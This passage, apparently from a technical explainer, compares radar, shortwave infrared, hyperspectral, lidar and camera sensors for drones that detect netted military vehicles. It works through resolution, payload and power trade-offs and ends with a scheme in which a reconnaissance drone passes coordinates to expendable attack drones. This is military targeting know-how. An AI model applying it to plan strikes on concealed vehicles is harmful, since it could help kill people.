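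Detection software for radar images can run in flight. *Real-Time Object Detection and Classification by UAV Equipped With SAR* (2022) combined YOLOv5 with conventional image analysis on a military-class drone, and found that together they located and classified objects better. The paper does not give a detection rate for camouflage nets.

Merging radar with a camera image is harder than merging colour and thermal images. A radar places each echo by its distance from the antenna, so the top of a tall object appears closer to the drone than its base. When the drone looks down at 45°, the top of a vehicle 3 m high shifts by about 3 m on the ground, which is more than the width of the truck in the earlier examples. It is therefore more practical to merge the detection decisions from each sensor than to merge the pixels.

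### Shortwave infrared, fine spectra and laser scanning

The Norwegian measurements showed that leaves and a generic net reflect differently at longer wavelengths. A shortwave infrared camera could exploit this difference, but the difference alone doesn't establish how often a detector would succeed. These cameras also need sunlight or a lamp, and their sensors are more expensive than ordinary ones because silicon stops responding at about 1,100 nm.

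A hyperspectral camera divides the light from each point into many narrow bands. Software can then search for known materials or for any spectrum that differs from its surroundings (*Hyperspectral Imaging*, 2025), so a net that matches the colour of grass may still stand out. But the evidence is thin. In *HyperCOD* (2026), Bai, Xu and colleagues present what they call the first demanding test collection for detecting camouflaged objects this way, and it contains only 350 images.

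Wang and colleagues used a 25-band near-infrared camera on a drone. Their detector found 59% of the camouflaged models, slightly fewer than the polarized-light detector found, and mistook some natural textures for vehicles. It used only two of the 25 bands and a grey image, because many bands carried much the same information.

Recording more spectral bands also lowers the spatial resolution of each one. The camera's chip has 2,048 × 1,088 pixels, so if 25 bands share them equally, each gets about 410 × 218. With 5.5 µm pixels and a 16 mm lens, each pixel covers 3.4 cm of ground from 100 m, but the spacing within each band is 17 cm. A 6 m truck then spans 35 pixels instead of 175. From 1,000 m it spans fewer than four, and many of those pixels mix light from the net and the grass beside it.

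Laser scanning, or lidar, measures distance by timing reflected light. It works at night and can reveal a vehicle's shape through the gaps in a net. If a scanner sends 100 pulses per square metre and 20% pass through the net, a truck with a 15 m² roof returns about 300 points. At 2%, it returns about 30, which may show a raised flat surface but are hardly enough to identify the vehicle. A solid cover blocks the pulses, though the scanner still records the cover as a mound. Wang and colleagues argue that lidar reveals shape and range but little about materials, and they did not test it. Public detection rates for netted vehicles are hard to find.

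### What a small drone can carry

Processing time is no longer the main obstacle to combining two bands. In the 2022 test of colour and infrared fusion, an onboard computer processed each pair of images in 28 milliseconds. The system by Wang and colleagues takes 16 milliseconds to process images from three cameras. Both could keep up with video at 25 frames per second.

Weight is harder to reduce. The power a multicopter needs to hover rises roughly with its mass raised to the 1.5. Adding 1 kg of sensors and electronics to a 2 kg drone means it needs about 1.8 times as much power, which cuts a 30-minute flight to 16 minutes, before counting the electricity the sensors use. The experimental radar described in the first section weighs just under 5 kg, too much for such a drone.

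Cost matters most for drones that crash into their targets, such as the Hornet, because every added sensor is lost with them. Colour and thermal cameras are light enough for many small drones, while radar, hyperspectral cameras and lidar make more sense on a larger reconnaissance drone that returns. The larger drone could find a netted vehicle and pass its coordinates to a cheaper attack drone, which would then need only a clear enough image to hit the right spot.
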